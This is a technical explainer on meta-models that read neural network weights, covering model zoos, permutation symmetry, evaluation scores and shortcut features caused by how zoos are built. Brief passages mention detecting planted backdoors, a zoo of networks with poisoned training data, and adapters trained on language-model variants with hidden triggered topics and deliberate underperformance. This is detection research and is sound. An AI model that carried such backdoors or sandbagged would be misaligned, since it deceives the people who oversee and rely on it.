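# Model zoo diversity, shortcut features and distribution shift in meta-models that read network weights

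## Networks as training data: zoos and meta-models

A trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed architecture that uses them to turn an input into an output. Weight space learning, a small branch of machine learning, treats these weights as data. Researchers collect many trained networks into a model zoo, then train another model, called a meta-model, that takes their weights as input. Papers also use "metanetwork", "neural functional network" and other names for much the same kind of model. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to clear up this inconsistency in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*.

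Some meta-models predict a property of the network they read, such as its accuracy or whether someone planted a backdoor in it (a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger in the input). Others produce the weights of a new network. Prediction is useful on public model hubs, where most models come with little documentation of their training data (*The Reference Matters*, 2026).

*Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) defines a zoo as a population of systematically generated networks, kept with the training configuration, weights and measured performance of each. These records supply the labels and are the only reliable way to find out afterwards how the networks differ. Some zoos keep several saved states, or checkpoints, from each training run. *Model Zoos* (2022), which presents a set of such datasets, therefore distinguishes a "model"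 (one network over all stages of its training) from a "model state" (its weights at a particular epoch, or pass through the training data).

### From recipe to weights to label

The formal setting used here follows Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. Take a training dataset S, a recipe λ and a seed s. The recipe holds the settings that somebody chooses: architecture, optimizer, learning rate and so on (and the dataset too, when a zoo mixes several). The seed is the number that fixes the random draws of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The training procedure A turns all of this into a weight vector:

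W = A(S, λ, s)

The resulting network has some property y. For accuracy, the true y is the expected share of correct answers over every image the data source could produce. Nobody can compute that, so Unterthiner and colleagues substitute the accuracy on a separate set of test images. Train K networks and the result is K pairs (W₁, y₁), …, (W_K, y_K). The meta-model F is whatever function, within its own model class, makes the average squared error small:

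(1/K) · Σ (F(W_k) − y_k)²

Predicting other properties mostly means changing the label and the loss. The label y is yes or no for backdoor detection, and one of a list of tasks for identifying what a model was fine-tuned to do.

With the data source fixed, W determines the accuracy completely, although the recipe alone does not if the seed can vary. A perfect rule from weights to accuracy therefore exists, but a low average error over K examples does not show that F resembles it.

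A fair objection to reading a network's weights is that one could simply test the network. Unterthiner and colleagues concede that running it on held-out images would probably give a very strong baseline, and say their real aim is to learn about training from the structure of weights. The case for reading weights is better for backdoors, because a tester who does not know the trigger can run many inputs without ever activating the backdoor.

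### The Small CNN Zoo

The Small CNN Zoo, which Unterthiner and colleagues released with their paper, is a useful example to keep in mind when reading about meta-models. It contains convolutional networks, in which each filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and produces a map of responses. The networks share one architecture, with three convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by a step that averages each response map to a single number and a dense layer with one output per class. The team kept the network small so that a predictor could take every weight as input.

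| Layer | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 16 filters × 1 channel × 9 = 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Convolution 2 | 16 filters × 16 channels × 9 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Convolution 3 | 16 filters × 16 channels × 9 = 2,304 | 16 | 2,320 |
| Dense | 16 inputs × 10 classes = 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Whole network | 4,912 | 58 | 4,970 |

They trained this architecture on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), and grayscale versions of CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). For each dataset, they drew 30,000 random combinations of training settings: optimizer, learning rate, weight regularization, dropout, activation function, the type and variance of the weight initialization, and the fraction of the training images used. Every run lasted 86 epochs, whether or not the network had converged. After they removed runs with numerical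 failures, between 29,987 and 29,999 networks remained per dataset, nearly 120,000 in all.

Each recipe got exactly one seed. Two networks that differ only in seed can be nearly identical, so if one were in the training half and the other in the test half, a predictor could score well by recognising a near-copy.

These networks are weak. The best reach 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN, and a large share do no better than chance. The zoo is still in use, though. In *Interfaces and Modules*, Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) report results on CIFAR-10 networks from a CNN zoo as one of their standard benchmarks. They also criticize the usual benchmarks for using only small networks from one architecture or a narrow family, which leaves transfer to larger, unfamiliar architectures poorly tested.

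### Why the order of neurons is a nuisance

The most direct input for a meta-model is the flattened weight vector, here all 4,970 numbers in a fixed order. But the order of neurons inside a layer is arbitrary.

Two hidden neurons are enough to show it. Let the first have incoming weight 2, bias 0 and outgoing weight 3, and let the second have incoming weight −1, bias 1 and outgoing weight 5. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, the network computes

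f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x) + 5·max(0, 1 − x)

Swapping the two neurons, along with their weights and biases, reorders the terms of the sum but leaves its value the same for every x. At x = 1, for example, both versions give 6. But the flattened vector, which lists incoming weights, then biases, then outgoing weights, changes from (2, −1, 0, 1, 3, 5) to (−1, 2, 1, 0, 5, 3). A meta-model that reads the vector position by position therefore receives different inputs for the same function and will typically give different outputs.

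The general statement takes one line. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and σ the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately. Replace the first layer's weights and biases by PW₁ and Pb₁, and the next layer's weights by W₂Pᵀ. Then

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x + b₁) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁)

because σ does not care about order and PᵀP is the identity. This is permutation symmetry. In a convolutional network whole filters trade places, along with the matching channels of the next layer. Three layers of 16 filters allow (16!)³ orderings, roughly 9 × 10³⁹ weight vectors for the same function, and a zoo contains one of them per network.

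A predictor trained on flattened vectors might still learn the symmetry from examples. Unterthiner and colleagues ran something close to a test of this on 1,000 CIFAR10 networks. When they shuffled the parameters within the three convolutional layers, keeping weights and biases separate, the predicted accuracy changed by 0.013 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the dense layer in the same way changed it by 0.059, and shuffling the entire vector across layers changed it by 0.110. Randomly shuffling single weights scrambles the filters instead of reordering them, and a network with scrambled filters would normally stop working. Since the prediction hardly changed when the convolutional layers were shuffled, the predictor is probably responding to the spread of values in those layers and much less to what the filters compute.

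### Other ways to feed in a network

Unterthiner and colleagues summarize each layer with seven statistics, computed separately for weights and biases: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. This gives a four-layer network 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 features in place of 4,970 parameters. Reordering neurons doesn't change these features, and they outperformed the full parameter vector in the paper's experiments. However, they discard all information about which neuron connects to which, so two networks can have the same 56 values and compute entirely different functions.

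A graph can represent a network's connections without depending on the order of its hidden neurons. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) turns each neuron into a node that carries its bias, and each connection into an edge that carries its weight. In a convolutional network, a node stands for a channel and an edge carries a whole flattened filter grid. A Small CNN Zoo network becomes a graph of 59 nodes (one for the grayscale input, 48 for the filters, 10 for the classes) and 688 edges. A graph neural network passes messages along the edges, using the same update rule at every node, so relabelling hidden nodes doesn't change a prediction about the whole network. Input and output neurons have fixed meanings, so the method gives each one its own position marker. A single meta-model of this kind can read networks of different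 depths and widths, which a flattened vector of fixed length does not allow.

Neuron graphs can take a lot of compute to process. Kozyra and Bronstein count about 84,000 neuron nodes in a transformer with 85 million parameters. They shrink the graph to 301 nodes by merging each set of neurons that must be reordered together into one node. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) pool neurons into layers and layers into blocks, and use the result on tasks that include backdoor detection. Their construction also puts layer statistics and neuron graphs on one scale, so choosing between these inputs is largely a choice of resolution. A meta-model that summarises every layer before passing any messages is essentially using layer statistics, while one that waits until the final readout to summarise is using the plain neuron graph.

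Meta-models can handle large networks by reading their weights as tokens, though this approach gives up on building in the permutation symmetry. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduces SANE, an autoencoder that splits a network into tokens somewhat as a language model splits text. SANE flattens each layer into a table with one row per output channel, cuts the rows into pieces of equal length (padding the last piece with zeros), and tags each piece with its place in the network. If a token held 48 numbers, the 144 weights of one second-layer filter in the Small CNN Zoo would fill three tokens, and the whole layer would fill 48 tokens. An encoder compresses each token into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the weights from it. They process a window of tokens at a time, so memory no longer limits the size of the network. To reduce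 the ordering problem, Schürholt and colleagues first permute every network to match one reference network as closely as possible, then add permuted copies during training.

SANE can generate networks as well as predict their properties. To predict a property, it averages a network's codes and fits a simple linear model to the average. To make a new network, it encodes a few example networks, estimates a probability distribution around their codes, draws new codes from it and decodes them into weights. It generates many candidates this way and keeps those that perform best on the target task.

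In the last form, the weights never appear as an input list. This form applies to large language models whose fine-tuned variants all start from one pretrained network, the base checkpoint M. LoRA fine-tunes such a model with relatively few trainable parameters by learning a change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, sets how many parameters the change has. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, take many fine-tuned variants Mᵢ, each with a known answer yᵢ to a question q such as "What topic were you trained on?". They then train one further LoRA adapter A so that Mᵢ with A added gives the answer yᵢ. The loss is the usual one for text, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, averaged over the variants. Afterwards they add A to a variant not used to train it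 and ask the same question.

In this set-up the examined model acts as the reader, with the adapter's help, and its fine-tuned weights affect the output because the computation runs through them. The variants still form a zoo. In one experiment Goel and colleagues made 4,760 variants, each with a different hidden topic tied to a trigger code, and held out 100 for testing. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scaled the idea up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with 682 training variants in eight categories of behaviour, from harmless quirks to deliberate underperformance.

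(There are also methods that feed a network chosen inputs and learn from its responses, which Han and colleagues class as "model-free". They avoid the ordering problem because reordering hidden neurons does not change the output.)

### Two scores

Two measures come up again and again in this literature. R² compares the squared error of the predictions with the squared error of always guessing the mean ȳ:

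R² = 1 − Σ(y_k − F(W_k))² / Σ(y_k − ȳ)²

A perfect predictor scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The score has no lower limit, so a predictor that makes large errors can fall well below zero.

Kendall's τ measures only how well the meta-model ranks networks. It is the share of network pairs in which the meta-model puts the better network first, minus the share in which it puts the worse one first. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for random ranking. If there are no ties and p is the share of pairs in the right order, then τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A τ of 0.6 therefore means that 80% of pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.9 means that 5% are still in the wrong order.

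τ and R² can disagree badly. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a meta-model overestimates each one by exactly 0.15. The ranking is perfect, so τ is 1, but the mean squared error is 0.0225 against a variance of 0.01, so R² is −1.25. Most MNIST networks in the Small CNN Zoo score above 60%, while the best CIFAR10 network stays below that, so a predictor trained on one collection and applied to the other may well rank the networks correctly but misjudge how accurate they are. A claim that a meta-model "transfers" can therefore mean that it ranks networks well or that it predicts their accuracies closely, depending on the score used.

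Unterthiner and colleagues raised the problem of transfer, which they called domain shift, from the start. A predictor fitted to networks trained on CIFAR10 may do well on similar networks, but they note that this doesn't guarantee it will do well on networks trained on SVHN or networks with another architecture. The training objective penalises errors only on weight vectors produced by the zoo's own recipes. On those vectors, a rule about how networks work can have the same error as one that reflects only how these particular 30,000 networks were made. This raises the question of what makes a rule learned from one zoo hold outside it.

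## What varies between the networks of a zoo, and the trace it leaves in the weights

Whether a meta-model's rule holds outside its zoo depends on how strongly each setting in a recipe marks the weights, and on which settings the zoo varied independently of one another. Researchers call these settings generating factors. They include the seed, the optimizer and other hyperparameters, the training data, the architecture and the training stage. (The distribution of the starting weights is another, with complications of its own.)

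### Reading the recipe from the weights

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, measured how much of a network's training recipe can be recovered from its weights. They trained 16,000 convolutional networks on five image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). For each network they randomly chose the dataset, learning rate, batch size, optimizer, activation function, initialization and whether to use data augmentation. They also randomized the architecture of 13,000 networks, using three to five convolutional layers, three to five dense layers, and several widths and filter sizes. The other 3,000 shared one architecture with 92,868 weights.

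They then trained classifiers to predict one setting at a time from the weights. The global classifiers used all the weights of a network with the fixed architecture. One kind was a deep network that slides filters along the flattened weight vector. The other was a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, which used 480 layer statistics: the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of each type of weight in each layer, plus the same eight numbers for the gradients of the weights (how sharply values change from one position to the next). The local classifiers used only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5% of an average network, and had to work on every architecture.

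The deep global classifier identified all six settings except batch size with fairly high accuracy. A linear support vector machine was nearly as accurate, especially for the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function. Many of a network's settings can therefore be predicted from layer statistics alone. The local deep classifiers also did well, helped by a larger training set.

These results are fairly convincing because Eilertsen and colleagues drew the settings independently and discarded networks that had failed to learn. A classifier could not identify the optimizer just by recognising an activation function that usually came with it, or by spotting a failed run. But the test networks came from the same random draw as the training networks, so the experiment shows that a classifier can infer the settings from the weights within one zoo, not whether it could identify the optimizer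 for a network from elsewhere.

### What each factor changes

The seed changes nearly every weight but usually affects behaviour very little. *Model Zoos* includes 1,000 small networks trained on STL-10 with the same recipe. The average cosine distance between their weight vectors is 99.8%, where 0% means that two vectors point the same way and 100% means that they are at right angles. Networks trained on the same dataset with varied recipes are no further apart, at 98.7%, but their accuracies vary much more, with a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points against 1.0 for the single-recipe networks. Some of the distance between networks with different seeds comes from the arbitrary order of neurons.

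A single random seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so the effect of data order alone is hard to isolate. Fine-tuning comes closer to isolating it. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers (ViTs, which process an image as a sequence of patches) from ten pretrained networks. During fine-tuning, the seed set only the data order and the starting weights of the new output layer. When they averaged the weights of networks that differed only in this seed, the resulting network was sometimes more accurate than the best individual network. Averaging networks that differed in any other fine-tuning setting almost always lowered accuracy. These results are consistent with data order moving the weights a short distance within one region.

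The optimizer leaves a much clearer trace. In the networks of Eilertsen and colleagues, most of the information about it was in the biases of the convolutional layers. In the ViT zoo, the optimizer can be identified from how far the weights moved from the pretrained network, which averaged 448 with AdamW and only 3.2 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Among networks above 65% accuracy, those trained with AdamW are also more accurate, averaging 80.1% compared with 72.8% for SGD. The AdamW networks score 13.6 points better on their training images than on new ones, a gap that the SGD networks do not have.

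The learning rate can change the weights a lot without much effect on accuracy. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.003 in the ViT zoo increases the average distance from the pretrained network from 90 to 513. Mean accuracy falls by only about one point, though the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones widens from 6 to 11 points. Eilertsen and colleagues found the trace of the activation function mainly in the dense layers, in the running averages stored by batch normalization, a step that rescales a layer's values. This is plausible, since the outputs of a sigmoid are always positive and those of tanh centre on zero.

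Training data leaves its clearest trace in the first convolutional layer. The most informative features there were the 1st and 99th percentiles of the filter gradients, which reflect how strongly the filters respond to edges, and edges differ from one image collection to another. The support vector machine did worse with statistics over the whole network, which blur this trace. Training data also largely determines how accurate a network can be.

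Architecture determines the number and shape of the weight matrices, so a meta-model that reads whole networks hardly needs to infer it. Architecture also affects the weight values. Local classifiers given only dense-layer weights could predict, to some extent, the filter size of the convolutional layers. Wider networks in this zoo tended to be more accurate, while those with more dense layers tended to be less accurate, probably because the added depth made them harder to train.

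The stage of training affects all the weights, though unevenly. Eilertsen and colleagues saved 20 states of every run and found that the weights nearest the input and the output move away from their starting values fastest. *Model Zoos* reports that a linear model trained on layer statistics predicts the epoch with an R² between 0.91 and 0.999 when all networks share a training recipe. When recipes vary, the R² drops to between 0.11 and 0.36, presumably because weights grow and spread at different speeds under different settings.

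### Why a legible factor is a possible shortcut

Consider a meta-model that can do only one thing: identify a factor c from the weights and return the average accuracy of the zoo's networks with that value of c. Its score is the share of the variance in accuracy that lies between the groups:

R² = Var(E[y | c]) / Var(y)

A meta-model can score a very high R² on a mixed zoo just by recognising which dataset each network was trained on. The single-recipe networks in *Model Zoos* average 91.1% accuracy on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the CIFAR-10 networks with the same small architecture average 48.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the two were pooled in equal numbers, the variance between datasets would be 21.2² ≈ 449 and the variance within them about 1.4. A meta-model that predicted only the average accuracy for each dataset would score an R² of 449/451, or 0.997,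 but could not tell which of two MNIST networks is better.

Hyperparameters can similarly help a meta-model predict accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues also fitted a linear model for each dataset to predict accuracy from the hyperparameters. On average, initialization had the largest influence, followed by the activation function and the optimizer. These three settings were also the easiest for their classifiers to identify from small pieces of a network. A meta-model trained to predict accuracy can therefore do fairly well by recognising the settings and returning the accuracy typical of them.

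Traces of the training recipe can be good evidence of a network's accuracy, as they would be if one optimizer produced worse networks everywhere. But the relation between a training choice and accuracy often depends on the rest of the recipe. Falk and colleagues gave SGD and AdamW the same learning rates, and at those rates SGD barely moved the weights. In a zoo where SGD had higher learning rates, the networks trained with it might no longer be less accurate.

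### Four things called diversity

In descriptions of model zoos, "diverse" can mean that a zoo contains many networks, that its weights are spread out, that its networks behave differently, or that its factors are crossed, meaning that every value of one factor occurs with every value of another. None of these properties guarantees the others.

The STL-10 networks above show that weights can be as spread out as possible while accuracies stay close together. A wide spread of accuracy also needs checking, because some of the networks may not have learned the task. In the zoos with varied recipes in *Model Zoos*, the rate at which two networks give the same answer peaks near 90% and again near 10%, which is what chance would produce with ten classes. Networks that did not learn the task therefore probably account for part of the behavioural spread, and a meta-model can score well just by separating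 them from the rest.

Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, similarly criticize earlier zoos for defining diversity by their generating factors. They argue that a spread in accuracy may still come from variations on the same kind of network. They instead use a classification from statistical physics that groups networks by load (the amount of data relative to the size of the model) and temperature (the noisiness of training). The classification has five regions, or phases. Networks within a phase are fairly alike, and their properties change abruptly at its borders. Training loss, the sharpness of the minimum and the presence of a low-loss path between two networks help to identify the phase. The similarity of the outputs of networks trained with different seeds also helps, because it separates a well-generalizing phase from an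 overfitted one with equally low training loss. If a zoo covers all five phases, its behavioural spread is harder to attribute to failed training runs.

Even so, covering every kind of behaviour would not ensure that factors are crossed. Take two hypothetical zoos of 4,000 networks each, in which the activation function affects accuracy and the optimizer does not:

| Optimizer | Activation | Networks in zoo A | Networks in zoo B | Mean accuracy |
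|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | ReLU | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Adam | tanh | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| SGD | ReLU | 0 | 1,000 | 60% |
| SGD | tanh | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

Suppose learning rate, weight decay and seed vary freely in every row, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points within each row. The two zoos then have the same size, the same range of accuracies and much the same variety of weights. In zoo A, a meta-model that reads only the optimizer scores an R² of 25/(25 + 9) ≈ 0.74, the same as one that reads only the activation function. No amount of extra data from zoo A would separate the two. In zoo B, a meta-model that reads only the optimizer scores an R² of zero. If the optimizer-only model from zoo A is tested on the two combinations that zoo A lacks, its predictions are off by 10 points on average and its R² falls to about −2.2.

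Filtering can produce the same problem in a zoo that started out crossed. Falk and colleagues pretrained seven of their ten networks with labels (supervised) and three without (contrastive pretraining, in which the network learns to match altered views of one image). They then fine-tuned each with both optimizers. Among the fine-tuned networks above 65% accuracy, the average kurtosis of the weights, a measure of how heavy the tails of their distribution are, is about 0.85 for supervised pretraining and about 3.06 for contrastive pretraining. The SGD networks in this filtered set average 0.83. Since SGD hardly moved the weights, it cannot have changed the kurtosis much, so almost all the SGD networks that passed the filter must come from supervised pretraining. In that subset, a trace of SGD is therefore also a sign of supervised pretraining.

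### What the main zoos vary

The main zoos differ a good deal in which factors they vary and in how they combine them:

| Zoo | Networks | What varies within a zoo | How the factors combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN Zoo | Nearly 120,000 in four collections | Optimizer, learning rate, regularization, dropout, activation, initialization, share of training data, seed | Random combinations, one seed per recipe |
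| *Model Zoos*: 16 varied-recipe zoos | About 39,000 | Initialization, activation, optimizer, weight decay, dropout, seed; in most, learning rate | Grid, with ten seeds per recipe |
| *Model Zoos*: 11 single-recipe zoos, three of them ResNet-18 | 1,000 each | Seed | Nothing to combine |
| Falk and colleagues: ViT zoo | 250 | Pretraining task and seed; output layer, optimizer, learning rate and fine-tuning seed | 24 fine-tuned variants of each of ten pretrained networks |
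| Schürholt and colleagues: phase-transition zoos | About 2,500 in 12 zoos | Load-like settings such as model width; temperature-like settings | Systematic variation across both axes |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues: ResNet-18 zoo | 1,600 | Peak learning rate, weight decay, seed | Independent random draws |
| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues: ViT zoo | 728 | Base checkpoint, optimizer, learning rate, weight decay, batch size, seed | Every base checkpoint covers the whole grid |
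| Kalogeropoulos and colleagues: varying ViT zoo | 1,015 | All of the above, plus width, depth and the relative width of internal layers | Base checkpoints balanced; learning rates depend on the optimizer |

Every zoo from the second row down also keeps several checkpoints per run. *Model Zoos* reports 3,844,360 saved states from its 50,360 networks, and about a third of those states come from sparsified versions.

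In most of these zoos, every network is trained on the same data. The 27 zoos of *Model Zoos* cover eight image datasets, for instance, but each zoo uses one dataset and one architecture. The phase-transition collection is the most varied: it has ten vision zoos that combine ResNets and ViTs with four datasets, one zoo of 264 GPT-2 language models, and one of 420 small networks trained to solve a physics equation. Its models have between 11,000 and 900 million parameters. Training a meta-model on just one of the twelve zoos covers only a small part of that variety.

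The varying ViT zoo shows how hard it is to vary architecture alone. Public pretrained ViTs exist in only a few sizes, each with its own pretraining recipes, so a zoo built from them would confound size with pretraining. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues instead cut every smaller network out of one of eight large base checkpoints, keeping the parts with the largest weights, and fine-tuned the result. This balances pretraining across sizes, but smaller networks keep less of their base checkpoint, so the trace of the cutting may grow as size shrinks. Optimizer and learning rate also remain linked in this zoo. Because the two optimizers work well at different rates, AdamW uses rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and SGD uses rates from 0.0003 to 0.01, overlapping only at 0.0003. This makes the effects of optimizer and learning rate hard to separate.

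Their backdoored networks are better controlled. For each of three attacks, they trained 200 ResNet-18 networks, each matched to a clean one with the same hyperparameters, seed and checkpoint schedule. The networks in a pair differ only in whether their training data was poisoned, so the other training settings can't reveal which one has the backdoor.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, which introduces these last zoos, justifies them partly by claiming that earlier ResNet-18 and ViT zoos "vary only the random seed". This is correct for the three ResNet-18 zoos in *Model Zoos*, which use one initialization method, activation function, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and weight decay, with 1,000 seeds each. But it is wrong for the ViT zoo, where Falk and colleagues also varied the pretraining task, the type of output layer, the optimizer and the learning rate. The measurements above show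 that these left large differences. The appendix of *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* also contradicts the claim, since it describes the Falk zoo as varying pretraining and fine-tuning and says that the new ViT zoo follows the same approach.

In their abstract, Falk and colleagues describe "a large span of generating factors", which is a fair description of the fine-tuning settings but less so of the zoo as a whole. All 250 networks share one architecture, one pretraining dataset (ImageNet-1k) and one fine-tuning dataset (CIFAR-100). The 240 fine-tuned networks come from ten parents, and the distances between parents are roughly ten times the distance from a parent to its fine-tuned variants. For a meta-model, the fine-tuned networks are therefore closer to ten tight clusters than to 240 separate examples. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues make the stronger complaint that only a small subset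 of the models is available, which they say is too few to serve as a benchmark.

### Seed-only zoos and the effect of checkpoints

All networks in a seed-only zoo share one recipe, so a meta-model cannot use differences between recipes as a shortcut, and researchers can study the effect of random variation on its own. *Model Zoos* included seed-only zoos for this purpose. But a meta-model trained on such a zoo gets no examples of how a different learning rate or weight decay changes the weights, so any network with a new recipe is outside its training distribution.

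Kalogeropoulos and colleagues object that predicting a property in such a zoo means predicting seed noise instead of real functional differences. The ResNet-18 results support this. Final accuracies in the CIFAR-10 zoo average 92.1% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so two networks typically differ by about 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 points. Two networks also disagree on 6.6% of the 10,000 test images on average. At that rate, the choice of test images alone could make the measured accuracies of two equally accurate networks differ, with a standard deviation of up to √(0.066/10,000) ≈ 0.26 points. Most of the difference that a meta-model would have to predict may therefore come from the choice of test images. The objection is weaker for some of the small networks, whose accuracies on SVHN have a standard deviation of 8 points even when all are trained with one recipe.

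Yet layer statistics predict accuracy in that same ResNet-18 zoo with an R² of 0.968, probably because the benchmark includes checkpoints from different stages of training. Accuracy rises steeply from the untrained network to the final one, so most of the variance in accuracy comes from the training stage. The same statistics predict the epoch with an R² of 0.996.

A meta-model can reach a high R² by reading only the epoch. Suppose that mean accuracy varies across epochs with a standard deviation of 10 points, while networks at the same epoch differ by only 1 point. A meta-model that predicts the average accuracy for each epoch then has an R² of 100/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.99. Kendall's τ can be nearly as high. With 51 checkpoints per run, only about one pair in 51 comes from the same epoch. If every network at a later epoch were more accurate than every network at an earlier one, a meta-model could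 order all the other pairs by epoch, guess the rest, and reach a τ of about 0.98, even though it could only guess which of two fully trained networks is better.

When the training recipe varies, a meta-model gains less from inferring the training stage. In the varied-recipe zoos of *Model Zoos*, layer statistics predict accuracy with an R² between 0.69 and 0.91 but predict the epoch poorly, so training stage can't explain most of the score. The recipe might explain it, since the same statistics identify which of four activation functions a network uses in 63% to 86% of cases. The ResNet-18 zoo of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues varies learning rate and weight decay but still counts the checkpoints at epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 as five separate samples. They keep all five in the same part of the split, so a meta-model is never tested on a run it saw in training. It can still benefit from learning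 that later checkpoints are usually better, unless the evaluation compares networks only with others at the same epoch.

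## Initialization: shared starting points and starting statistics

Every weight of a trained network is its starting value plus whatever training added to it:

W = W₀ + Δ

If all networks in a zoo use the same seed or come from the same pretrained parent, they share the whole vector of starting weights, W₀. If each network draws its own starting weights from the same distribution, the individual values differ, but the networks share the same spread of values in each layer. A meta-model can exploit either regularity within its zoo, but the two regularities stop holding under different conditions.

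### Starting from one vector

A linear meta-model shows most simply why a shared start helps. It multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its prediction splits into two parts:

β·W = β·W₀ + β·Δ

With a shared start, β·W₀ is the same for every network, so the intercept absorbs it and the meta-model in effect reads only the changes that training made. With random starts, β·W₀ differs from network to network and acts as noise. If weights start with a standard deviation of 0.1 and training typically moves them by 0.03, the starting values account for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0009), or about 92%, of the variance of each weight across the zoo.

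A shared start also initially gives all the networks the same neuron order, out of many equivalent ones. The fifth filter of a layer, for example, starts out identical in every network and keeps a similar role as long as training does not move it too far. In that case, a meta-model that ignores permutation symmetry loses little.

*Hyper-Representations* (2021) tested how much this matters by training MNIST zoos of about the same size with fixed and with random seeds. *Model Zoos* repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with ten networks per recipe. In its fixed-seed zoos every recipe uses seeds 1 to 10, and networks with the same seed and initialization method start from an identical vector. Four initialization methods and ten seeds give 40 starting vectors, and on MNIST 64 networks with different recipes begin at each. Schürholt (2024), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Hyper-Representations*,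 reports the scores of linear models for both sets of zoos:

| MNIST zoo | Accuracy from raw weights (R²) | Accuracy from layer statistics (R²) | Initialization method from raw weights | Initialization method from layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed per recipe, fixed | 0.74 | 0.73 | 88% | 63% |
| One seed per recipe, random | −0.06 | 0.60 | 38% | 56% |
| Five seeds per recipe, fixed | 0.58 | 0.75 | 81% | 55% |
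| Five seeds per recipe, random | −0.13 | 0.75 | 36% | 47% |
| Ten seeds per recipe, fixed | 0.67 | 0.70 | 94% | 80% |
| Ten seeds per recipe, random | −0.11 | 0.69 | 43% | 78% |

A linear model on raw weights predicts accuracy less well when seeds are random than when they are fixed. This holds in all eight pairs of ten-seed zoos. Seven pairs cover five image datasets, two of them with two architectures, and the eighth covers handwritten postal digits. R² is between 0.62 and 0.84 with fixed seeds and between −0.80 and 0.50 with random seeds, where a negative value is worse than guessing the mean. With layer statistics instead of raw weights, R² differs by less than 0.04 within each pair.

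In the one-seed zoos, though, layer statistics also become less predictive when the seeds are made random, dropping from 0.73 to 0.60. This may be because some layers are small. The measured variance of 200 random weights fluctuates by about 10% from draw to draw, and a fixed seed removes that fluctuation.

The train-test split keeps all checkpoints of a run together but does not separate runs by starting vector. Nearly every test network in the fixed-seed zoo therefore starts from a vector that also appears in the training set, so the fixed-seed scores mostly measure performance on familiar starting vectors. Schürholt similarly warns that one seed shared across models "might create shortcuts in the weight space", meaning features that predict the label only because of how the zoo was made.

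The usual initialization methods all draw weights symmetrically around zero. With random seeds, the average starting vector is therefore close to zero for every method, so a linear rule on raw weights has little to distinguish the methods by. With a fixed seed, each method produces the same starting vector every time, different from those of the other methods, and a linear rule can identify the method by matching that vector.

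Schürholt also compares average distances between networks and finds that repeated starting points hardly reduce the diversity of the trained weights. The average is a weak test of this because only about 2.5% of pairs share a starting vector. In the STL-10 zoos with the smaller architecture, the mean cosine distance is 96.8% with fixed seeds and 98.7% with random ones. If the pairs that share a starting vector account for this whole drop of 1.9 points, their weights must be much more similar than those of other pairs.

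The Small CNN Zoo may belong with the fixed-seed zoos. It has one seed per recipe, and *Hyper-Representations* (2021) describes that seed as the same for all recipes. Consistent with this, a classifier identifies the initialization method from raw weights in 91% to 96% of cases, compared with at most 49% in the random-seed zoos above. This does not prove the description, because the Small CNN Zoo is also much larger, which makes classification easier. If the description is right, moving a meta-model from the zoo's MNIST networks to its SVHN networks could change the networks' training data but not their starting draws.

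### Networks with a common ancestor

Outside research zoos, networks usually share a starting point because people fine-tune the same pretrained model. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) use the term Model Tree for a root model and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate models. Two trees can have the same architecture. For example, DINO and MAE are vision transformers with identical layer shapes, but they were pretrained separately, so models fine-tuned from them belong to separate trees.

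To measure the effect, Horwitz and colleagues trained two populations of 500 small ResNets. Each network learned to distinguish 25 classes, chosen at random from a pool of 50 CIFAR-100 classes, and the meta-model had to predict which 25. In one population, every network started from the weights of a single network trained for one epoch on 25 other classes. In the other, each network started from its own random weights. A linear meta-model scored 0.844 on the population with shared starting weights and 0.502 on the one with separate random weights (guessing gives 0.5).

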